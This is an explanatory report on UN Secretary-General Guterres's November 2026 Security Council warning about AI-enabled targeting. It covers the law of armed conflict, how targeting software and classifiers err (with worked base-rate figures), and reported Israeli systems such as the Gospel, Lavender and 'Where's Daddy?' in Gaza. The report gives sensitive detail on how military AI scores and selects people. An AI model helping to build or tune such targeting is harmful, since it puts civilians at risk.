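# Guterres's November 2026 warning that wars are proving grounds for AI targeting

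## What Guterres told the Security Council

On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. A proving ground is a place, normally a closed range, where armed forces and manufacturers test and improve weapons. AI-enabled targeting is the use of artificial intelligence at any step between finding a possible target and striking it. It includes software that sifts drone footage, software that recommends a building or person to an officer for attack, and drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. Guterres also said that algorithms reportedly play a growing part in life-and-death decisions.

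### The debate

The Council was holding an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. In an open debate, countries that are not among the Council's fifteen members can also ask to speak. These debates let governments put their positions on record and seldom end in a decision.

Latvia called this debate. The Council's presidency passes to a new member every month, and the country that holds it can arrange debates on themes it chooses. Latvia held it for the first time in November 2026. Its priorities were Ukraine and the challenges and opportunities of new technologies, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). Three people from outside government also took part, according to *Secretario general de la ONU advierte sobre el uso militar*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried by CNN Chile: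 Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war; Jenna Russo, director of research at the International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York; and Frederick Humphries, a corporate vice-president of Microsoft.

Two months earlier, Council members had heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio ask for controls on AI, according to La Nación's *Los líderes tecnológicos llevaron la alarma por la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

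A Secretary-General's speech is not binding. Under the UN Charter, member states have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Secretary-General's. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and may bring threats to peace to the Council's attention, but has no vote there. Guterres was also near the end of what CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) called a decade-long tenure, and had given his last address to the General Assembly in September.

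### The passage on war

News agencies mostly paraphrased the speech, so only the passages in quotation marks are reliable as Guterres's exact words. The fullest English account is *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Readers can check most of the clauses against two Spanish-language reports, one from EFE and the other Arcia's *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz* (2026), written for the Cuban agency Prensa Latina.

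Guterres credited AI with helping to forecast hunger and displacement, find and clear landmines, and evacuate wounded people from dangerous areas in unmanned vehicles. He then set out three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace: its use on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods (which can wreck a peace process), and an uncontrolled race between companies and between states. Only the first concerns targeting. He opened that part with the sentence about proving grounds, which Xinhua, Arcia and EFE all report as a plain assertion, with no "reportedly".

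Guterres then turned to autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person directing it. He said AI is driving greater autonomy across military functions. The agencies differ slightly on what he said next. EFE quotes him, in Spanish, as saying that autonomy is growing in all military functions, from gathering information to selecting targets. Xinhua and Arcia place the range from intelligence to target selection in the following sentence, about algorithms, where it is qualified by the words "it is reported". In EFE's version, Guterres stated as fact that machines are acting more independently in choosing targets, while in the other he passed on reports that algorithms influence the choice. The second version seems likelier, since two agencies have it and he had built a sentence the same way in a speech to the Council in December 2024.

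He then said these capabilities are within reach of both states and non-state armed groups. None of the accounts reports him giving an example of such a group. He was describing access, not claiming that any group has an AI targeting system in use. Alongside this, he warned that AI can add to risks in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences.

Guterres called the potential integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems "a recipe for catastrophe". Leaders use these networks to receive warning of an attack, decide what to do and send the order. He said that only people should ever decide whether to use nuclear weapons, until the world is rid of them.

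Guterres then said that AI must not be allowed to erode "the fundamental principle of human control over the use of force". He did not define human control in any of these accounts. It is best understood as a person's real ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force, not just to approve it as a formality. Much of the argument over military AI is about whether a given army has that ability or only the formal approval.

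Finally, Guterres turned to responsibility. Arcia and EFE both report him saying that when civilians die or somebody violates human rights, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it". Xinhua reports him saying that AI must not become "a convenient alibi". He said technology companies should face up to the legal risks they run if their services contribute to violations of international law. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

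He ended the passage by again calling for urgent negotiations on a treaty about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the ambassadors, according to *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a page from the UN's news service republished by Global Issues.

### How much the wording claims

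Guterres said that algorithms are increasingly *shaping* life-and-death decisions, a more cautious claim than many retellings suggest. An algorithm can shape a decision by ranking the names on a list or leaving one off, while a person still gives the order. Saying that it *makes* the decision would mean that no person does. Guterres also condemned machines that kill without human control and said the world must refuse them, but the agencies do not report him saying that such machines are being used in any current war.

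The phrase "it is reported" further limits the claim that algorithms have growing influence. Guterres was relaying reports, which he did not identify, rather than presenting a UN finding, so the claim can be no stronger than those reports. He stated the proving-ground claim without qualification but gave nothing to support it.

Some of this caution was gone within hours. EFE's reporter kept the verb fairly close, writing that algorithms intervene more and more in life-and-death decisions, but dropped "it is reported". Cooperativa.cl's *ONU* (2026), a Chilean radio station's version of EFE's story, ran under a summary line in which current wars are experimental settings where algorithms *decide* over life and death. On the evidence of the longer accounts, Guterres did not make that claim or call the wars "laboratories". That word is not in Xinhua's, Arcia's or EFE's account, and the two Spanish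 reports use *campos de prueba* or *campos de pruebas*, the ordinary expression for a testing ground.

He does not name a war, an army, a company or a weapon in any of these accounts. Diplomatic habit probably explains a lot of this. A Secretary-General needs the cooperation of every member state, including the permanent members of the Council, and a general warning gives no delegation a reason to use its speaking time on a rebuttal. But "today's wars" could mean all of them or two of them, and nobody can show the statement to be right or wrong without first deciding which wars and which systems it is about.

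Other speakers had been less guarded in earlier Council debates on AI. In December 2024, Guyana's delegate was among those who voiced concern about the use of AI in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, according to the United Nations press summary *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. At the next such debate, in September 2025, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, named Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine as "testing grounds" for the military use of new technologies. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that his country's recent fighting with India was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Both statements are in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. They are evidence of what the two governments alleged, and Pakistan was a party to the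 conflict it described, but they name particular wars and so can be checked.

### Earlier versions of the claim

Three years earlier, at the Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, Guterres warned about cyberattacks, deepfakes, malfunctioning systems and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals, who he thought could easily get access to it (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He said cyberattacks were already happening, but spoke of military applications as a future risk that "could have very serious consequences". He did not describe any war as a testing ground.

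In December 2024 he told the Council that recent conflicts had already become "testing grounds for AI military applications". According to the United Nations summary, he added that algorithms had reportedly been used in making life-and-death decisions, from intelligence-based assessments to target selection. The war in Gaza had begun since his earlier remarks, but the summary does not show him connecting it to these developments.

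The November 2026 sentence is narrower than the 2024 version in one respect and bolder in another. It is narrower because "AI-enabled targeting" is about whom and what an army attacks, whereas "AI military applications" could include logistics, translation or aircraft maintenance. It is bolder because Guterres had earlier said that algorithms had played a part, and now said that their part was growing. He kept the hedge and again declined to name a war. The change from "testing" to "proving" probably means little. Small differences such as "used in making" versus "shaping" may also come from the people who recorded his words, because the 2024 wording is from a press officer's summary and the 2026 wording is from news agencies.

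Guterres reused whole sentences almost unchanged. In 2024 he said that no country should design, develop, deploy or use military applications of AI that violate international humanitarian and human rights law (UN Geneva, 2024), and Arcia quotes nearly the same sentence from him in November 2026. The repetition suggests that his office was updating a settled position for each occasion, more than responding to a new discovery in the autumn of 2026.

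The UN's summary of his September 2025 speech is only a couple of paragraphs long, too short to show whether he used the testing-ground image again. It includes his line that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm" and his demand for human control and judgment in every use of force. He also wanted a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

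The speeches differ most on the date. In 2023 Guterres said he would call for negotiations to be concluded by 2026, but in November 2026, with five weeks of the year left, he asked states to launch them. Eight days before the debate, he had sent a video message to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reported that he urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A push by around 100 countries to open negotiations there failed that week.

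The UN has not always been as careful as Guterres. In July 2026, its news service reported on his speech to a UN meeting on AI governance and wrote that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, where "killer robots" were "already the norm". The sentence, which appears in Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), is the reporter's own and does not quote Guterres. It is hard to reconcile with what he told the Council four months later, when he spoke of killer robots as something to keep out of the future.

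### The law he appealed to

Guterres said humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions, "guided by international law and ethical principles". The relevant law is mainly international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It applies whatever tools an army uses, and three of its rules govern the choice of targets.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require an attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target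 turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

Suppose a program marks a house as a command post. Distinction requires someone to establish whether it is one. Proportionality requires someone to estimate who else is inside and weigh their lives against what the strike would achieve, which is a value judgment as well as a count. Precautions require someone to check again if the information is old, because a family may have moved in since the program last had data on the house. Software can supply facts for all of this, but it can also propose targets faster than people can check them, and an army may then break the rules even if no machine fires a weapon.

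ICRC president Spoljaric raised this danger at the same meeting, cautioning that AI-powered decision-support systems could generate targeting decisions on a large scale that violate humanitarian law, according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026), a report for the Syrian state agency SANA that draws on UN News. Such systems sort data, propose targets or rank options, but a person gives the order to strike. Her warning fits the sentence about algorithms shaping decisions better than Guterres's proposed treaty does, because the treaty concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It would not cover a list of proposed targets that an officer approves one at a time, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each.

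## What AI-enabled targeting is

Guterres did not define AI-enabled targeting, and the phrase covers tools that have little in common and are used at different points before an attack. His June 2025 report on military AI gives some idea of what he may have meant. According to a summary by UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, the report lists AI tools that generate strike recommendations, databases that link people to armed groups, and uncrewed systems that steer their own final approach despite electronic interference. It also mentions air defences that governments say can detect and intercept threats by themselves.

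### The targeting cycle

Armed forces attack planned targets through a process that their manuals call the targeting cycle. They find a possible target, identify it, approve an attack, strike, and assess the result. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condensed several national versions of the cycle into four phases. Commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, units carry out the mission, and analysts assess its effect. In practice the phases overlap, and staff may still be adding targets to a list while aircraft are in the air.

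AI seems to contribute least at the start of the targeting process, when the overall goals of a campaign are set. Blanchard and Bruun think its use there is more an aspiration than a reality, although AI-assisted war games may influence the goals indirectly.

Much of AI-enabled targeting consists of analysing images. Engineers train an object detector on large numbers of labelled images until it can draw a box around, say, a tank in new footage and attach a confidence score. An analyst can then look at a few dozen boxes instead of hours of video. Other programs process speech and text. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that its maker, Primer, says filters music out of intercepted audio, translates Russian speech and condenses it into bullet points. They warn that a poorly trained system may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious.

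*Identifying people.* Detection software can find a man on a roof but can't tell who he is. To identify him, software can combine several kinds of record. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs. If a phone is at one address every night and spends three afternoons a week in a building that analysts associate with an armed group, software can link the phone's movements to the address, and the address to a name. The army is still tracking a phone, though, and the man's brother may be carrying it.

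*Scoring.* Some programs also rate people or buildings as possible targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that suggests a person if data about his daily life correlate with data about other suspects. He therefore gets a high score for resembling existing suspects, and any mistakes in the old list carry over to the new one. Wood and colleagues list phone calls, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence as inputs to such a score. Frequent changes of residence are a questionable indicator in a war that has driven families from one shelter to the next. According to press reports, Israel's Lavender scores people in this way, while its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures.

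*Planning the attack.* Planners match the weapon to the target, a job known as weaponeering, and estimate who else is likely to be hurt. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that AI could combine blast radius, population density and the time of day to advise whether a strike would be lawful. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, according to the ICRC, and commanders treat the result as one source among several. AI could save lives, for example by showing that the same bomb would kill far fewer people at another hour. But the estimate depends on knowing where people are, and that information goes out of date when they flee.

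*Approving.* A person with the authority to do so then orders the attack or refuses it, perhaps after software has ranked the possible targets.

Software can help carry out a strike by tracking a moving target or alerting operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a certain place. On the weapon itself, it can provide terminal guidance, steering a drone over the last stretch of its flight.

AI programs can help assess a strike by comparing images from before and after it to estimate the damage, which helps commanders decide whether to attack again. Engineers can also use the results to retrain the targeting software, but this is useful only if somebody has established independently who died. If analysts record the dead as fighters because the software had flagged them, the records will make the software appear right in every case, and retraining on them will reinforce its mistakes.

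### Three kinds of system

The term "AI targeting" covers software that proposes targets, platforms that merge data and speed up approval, and weapons that recognise targets themselves. An army may have any one of these without the others.

Target-proposing software produces candidates for attack, such as names or coordinates. Wood and colleagues consider it more troubling than software that only processes intelligence, because it lets people hand over the task of choosing who might die, but they concede that both kinds can make exactly the same mistakes. A detector that draws a box around every truck in drone footage is a borderline case. It recommends nothing, but if a drone unit routinely fires at whatever is boxed, each box is in effect a proposal. A change in the unit's orders could therefore turn one kind of software into the other without anyone changing the code.

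A data-merging platform shows information from many sources on one screen and may also carry the requests and approvals that lead to a strike. The US military's Maven is a prominent example. Another is MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. Wood and colleagues report that it draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir claims that users can ask it questions in plain English and set conditions that trigger an alert.

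Such a platform mainly saves an army time. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, warned journalists in October 2026 that AI was shortening the interval between identifying a target and striking it, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). A shorter interval helps when the target is a missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, but a house won't move, so striking it sooner mostly removes the chance to learn more first. Blanchard and Bruun argue that higher speed also lets an army carry out more attacks before it discovers that civilians are present.

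A platform connected directly to a weapon is the borderline case. In some experimental programmes, according to Blanchard and Bruun, the software automatically cues a weapon for its human user. The user still decides whether to fire, but there may be no other step where someone could catch a mistake.

Weapons that recognise targets carry the software on board or in a launcher. They predate the current wave of AI. Wood and colleagues cite anti-radar missiles such as Israel's Harpy and anti-ship missiles that can pick out one vessel in a group.

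Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian companies sell as an answer to Russian jamming, is harder to classify. A pilot watching a drone's video feed marks an armoured vehicle, and the software keeps the drone on course for it even if the radio link fails. So far, a person has chosen the target and the software has only flown the drone. But if the vehicle drives behind a barn, a similar one comes out, and the software locks on to the closest match, the drone will hit a vehicle nobody chose. Wood and colleagues conclude that such drones, as used, will often not be properly autonomous weapons, though they remain capable of operating as such.

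### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Diplomats and lawyers mostly work with two categories. Autonomous weapon systems attack without further human action once activated, while decision-support systems leave a person to order the attack. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems may describe a situation, forecast what will happen or recommend an action. They include software that proposes targets and platforms that merge data.

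Until about 2023, the international debate was mostly about autonomous weapons. Reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine then drew policymakers' attention to decision support, according to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Dorsey and Bo (2025) wrote in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that scholars had still paid comparatively little attention to decision-support systems.

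The two categories differ in what the human decides. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance what kind of target to attack, for instance any radar of a certain type within a certain area over the next two hours, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it finds there. The user of a decision-support system decides about one particular target, relying on information that software has filtered.

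An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Limits on area, duration and type of target reduce the danger from an autonomous weapon, as does a working off switch. With decision support, safety depends on whether users can and do challenge the output.

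Some systems move between the categories. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Decision support can also move closer to autonomy without a change of settings. The ICRC warns that a user who launches an attack based solely on the software's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Blanchard and Bruun call the worst case a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

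The ICRC also wants armies never to feed target recommendations from decision-support software directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. If they did, one program would pick the person and another would carry out the attack, with no human making a decision about that individual.

### How a classifier errs

Object detectors and scoring programs both rely on classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as tank and tractor, or fighter and civilian. A classifier typically gives each case a score, and people set a threshold above which the case counts as a hit. A civilian who scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a fighter who scores below it is a false negative, or miss.

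Some errors come from the examples in the training data. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a system that treats people who carry arms by custom as threats because its training did not cover places with that custom. They also describe drone software that mistakes a civilian man for a combatant because most combatants in its data were men. A system for spotting temporary command centres might misread a peaceful gathering as enemy activity if its data do not reflect local religious practice, according to the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025).

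Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that a system that passes its tests in one environment, such as a desert, may do worse in another, such as snow. Enemies also adapt during a war. The ICRC notes in its submission that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a targeting algorithm was trained on enough data, because the number of frames alone does not show whether the training was adequate. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film, though the comparison is loose, since engineers presumably chose varied stills.

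Better data would reduce these errors, but another problem arises from simple arithmetic even when a classifier performs well. The following example is invented.

A territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A program scores every adult. It flags 90% of the fighters, which is 18,000 people, and misses the other 2,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 adults who are not fighters, which is 9,800 people. The list has 27,800 names, and about 35% of them are not fighters.

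The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (c × b) ÷ (c × b + w × (1 − b))

Here *c* is the share of fighters the program correctly flags, *w* is the share of other people it wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate, the share of fighters in the whole population. If *c* is 0.9, *w* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.02, the result is about 0.65.

The army can move the threshold. Suppose a looser one flags 97% of fighters and 5% of everyone else, while a stricter one flags 60% of fighters and 0.1% of everyone else.

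| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others flagged | Share of the list who are not fighters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 19,400 | 600 | 49,000 | 72% | 95.0% |
| Original | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 35% | 98.8% |
| Stricter | 12,000 | 8,000 | 980 | 8% | 99.1% |

Moving from the original threshold to the looser one adds 1,400 fighters and 39,200 other people to the list, or 28 other people for every extra fighter. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so choosing one means deciding how many civilians to put at risk for each additional fighter. An army short of targets can also lengthen its list instantly by loosening the threshold, without learning anything new about the people on it.

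The base rate, meaning the share of fighters among the people scored, matters just as much. If the original program scores 1,000 people on a front line, 900 of them soldiers, it flags 810 soldiers and one other person. In a city of 1,000,000 adults, 2,000 of them fighters, the same program with the same error rates flags 1,800 fighters and 9,980 other people, so 85% of the people it flags are not fighters.

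An "accuracy" figure therefore means little by itself. In the original example, the program classifies 98.8% of adults correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would score 98%. An official who called the program "90% accurate" might mean that it flags 90% of fighters, but a listener could easily think that 90% of the people on the list are fighters, when the true figure is 65%.

The result also depends on who counts as a fighter. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 are payroll clerks and other civilian staff of the armed group, and the program flags 90% of them too. If a lawyer counts them as civilians, the number of people wrongly on the list rises from 9,800 to 14,300, just over half the list. Overall accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 98.4%. In a real war, nobody has a verified register of fighters to measure against, so any such figure compares the program's output with analysts' opinions.

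Investigators can use a list like this as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of states coming to treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". A figure of 65% describes the list as a whole, but the rule of distinction applies to each person on it. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

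Checking the 27,800 names in the example at twenty minutes each would take more than 9,000 hours of work. Analysts would also have to use evidence other than the phone records behind the score, because anyone who goes back to those records is likely to repeat the program's mistake.

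## Software that proposes targets: Israel in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of software that proposes targets probably come from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinian dead by September 2026, according to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026).

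Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from two +972 Magazine investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, produced with Local Call, the magazine's Hebrew sister publication. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) described the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which proposes buildings as targets. *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described Lavender, which rates people, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerts officers when a person they are looking for comes home.

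For the Gospel investigation, Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. Some described earlier campaigns. For the Lavender investigation, he spoke to six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He named none of these people, and some may have spoken to him for both investigations, so there may be fewer than thirteen sources. According to Fortune (2024), +972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage of Lavender is not independent confirmation.

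In a talk covered by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Abraham said some of his sources felt they had committed crimes and wanted Israelis to know, while others saw nothing wrong with what they had done. People who defend a practice have little reason to invent it, so the second group is in some ways more useful. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., supplied several of the best-known figures and said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

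### The Gospel

According to Abraham's sources, the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends places to bomb. These include the homes of people Israel suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes the basic function in much the same way. Its public explanation, last updated in October 2026, describes a tool that merges separate datasets and suggests buildings or other objects that may have links to an armed group. An analyst then has to independently examine the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it.

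Abraham's sources disagreed about how much checking took place. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, which the army set up in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI. He said staff had no time to look deeply into a target and their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

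The military now says its tools cannot select or generate targets on their own, but it used to describe them as doing more. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel allowed automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army's AI "machine" had generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had once found about 50 a year in Gaza. These statements are compatible with the current one if Kochavi's 100 a day were suggestions that analysts still had to check, rather than verified targets.

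The pace of bombing certainly rose. +972 Magazine compared the number of targets that Israel attacked in five campaigns in Gaza, which gives these daily averages:

| Campaign | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First 35 days of the current war | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

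Intelligence sources told Abraham that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for ten days to three weeks. In 2023 the air force kept up more than twice that pace for five weeks. Abraham suggested that the Gospel might explain why the targets did not run out.

The software probably isn't the whole explanation, because Israel already had it in 2021. The military says it first used the Gospel operationally that year, and IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, says Fire Factory, a program for planning air strikes, was first used in combat during that year's campaign. Yet Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021 than in 2012. By 2023 the Gospel may have improved, or staff may have built up a stock of proposals, but the army had also changed its policy on what to attack.

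The military counted 1,329 "power targets" among the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. The category includes residential towers, universities, banks and government offices. Three of Abraham's sources, who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier wars, said the aim was to pressure Hamas by harming civilian society. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official said Hamas had something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could. If that is right, the army could have added many targets to its list just by loosening its rule about high-rises.

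### Lavender

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Engineers train it on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The program identifies traits these people share, searches for those traits in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents, and gives a high rating to anyone with several of them. Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

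Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out in an analysis of four Israeli tools that nobody can know all the traits Lavender uses without access to it. The best clue is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. It describes a "target machine" very much like Lavender and lists traits such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Sariel wrote that people would choose the first traits and the machine would later find others by itself.

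A second clue is a talk that the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave in February 2023 about software "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. It used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, because nobody has established which of them are civilians. The program therefore has no confirmed civilians to compare with the labelled militants.

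Lavender's results depend heavily on whom its engineers label as militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. That would make Lavender more likely to flag other people who communicate like civil defence workers. Officers also said that Lavender had flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

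The military denies having such a program. In April 2024 it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence sources and that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). That is hard to reconcile with the talk by Unit 8200's own AI chief, who said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the tool had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. The denial could still be true if he was describing a different tool that the army no longer used. He also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which is the military's position too.

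The officers' most serious charge was that the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. They said that staff at first used Lavender only as an additional aid, and that the army gave this permission about two weeks into the war, after checking the program's accuracy. For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. Staff could often tell by listening to a voice. They then considered separately how many civilians the strike might kill. One source said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

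The military says that an analyst must verify every target independently, that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he is in the database, and that commanders, not intelligence analysts, approve strikes. Most of its public explanation describes what its procedures require, which does not disprove the officers' account, because officers can work around a procedure. But the military also told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually, which is false if the officers are right about the junior targets.

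### "Where's Daddy?"

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs used to choose when and where to attack someone who is already on a list. Israeli surveillance systems link people in Gaza to their family homes, and the program tracks thousands of these people at once. When one appears to have gone home, it alerts a targeting officer, who then marks the house for bombing. According to Human Rights Watch, press accounts describe the program as relying on mobile phone locations.

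In the first two weeks of the war, the officers said, staff entered several thousand people into such programs, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. They later added everyone Lavender had marked. One source said he had added about 1,200 names in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. In hindsight, he considered it a serious decision that someone more senior should have made.

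One officer, A., gave the example of a militant in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children, and said that most of the people killed in strikes on homes were therefore women and children. The sources said the army preferred to strike homes largely because it could find people there more easily, and that there was usually no military activity in the house. They agreed with the military that Hamas puts tunnels and weapons among civilians, but regarded the strikes on family homes as a separate choice. The military denies that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

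B. said the most common error happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else, and the army bombed that person at home with his family. In other cases the army bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked in real time that he was still there.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Abraham described, but could not confirm how the tool works. The organization concluded that phone location is too imprecise to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. The military's public explanation covers the Gospel and Lavender but does not mention "Where's Daddy?".

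### The officers' figures

The best-known numbers all come from the Lavender investigation, though not all from the same number of people.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | There is no such kill list |
| About 10% of the people it selected were not militants | B. and other officers, citing an internal check | The military uses no AI that identifies terrorist operatives |
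| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target | B., about his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two officers, one for each number | Officers assess each strike individually and not by category |
| The army used only unguided bombs against junior militants | Three officers | Most munitions are precision-guided, and aircraft aim the others accurately |

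The number of people the program flagged as targets peaked at 37,000. B. said that the total changed constantly because it depended on where staff set the threshold, and that they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. The program then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

The number also does not fit easily with Israel's estimate, which Abraham had reported in November 2023, that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, about 3,300 more than Israel thought Hamas had. The extra militants could have belonged to Islamic Jihad, or the estimate could have been too low. More than 10% of the names may also have been wrong when the list was at its longest.

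Intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, checked them by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, which implies a 10% error rate. Because the sample came from the program's own selections, this rate estimates the share of wrong names on the list, unlike many "accuracy" figures. The estimate is only approximate. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%.

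A 10 per cent error rate across the 37,000 people Lavender marked would mean about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The officers did not say how many of the marked people the army attacked, so this is not a count of people Israel wrongly killed. One officer, C., said that staff who called off a strike could move on at once because another 36,000 targets were waiting. The error rate also comes from a sample taken at one threshold, which staff sometimes lowered. If the staff who checked the sample counted a policeman as a Hamas operative, they did not record him as an error.

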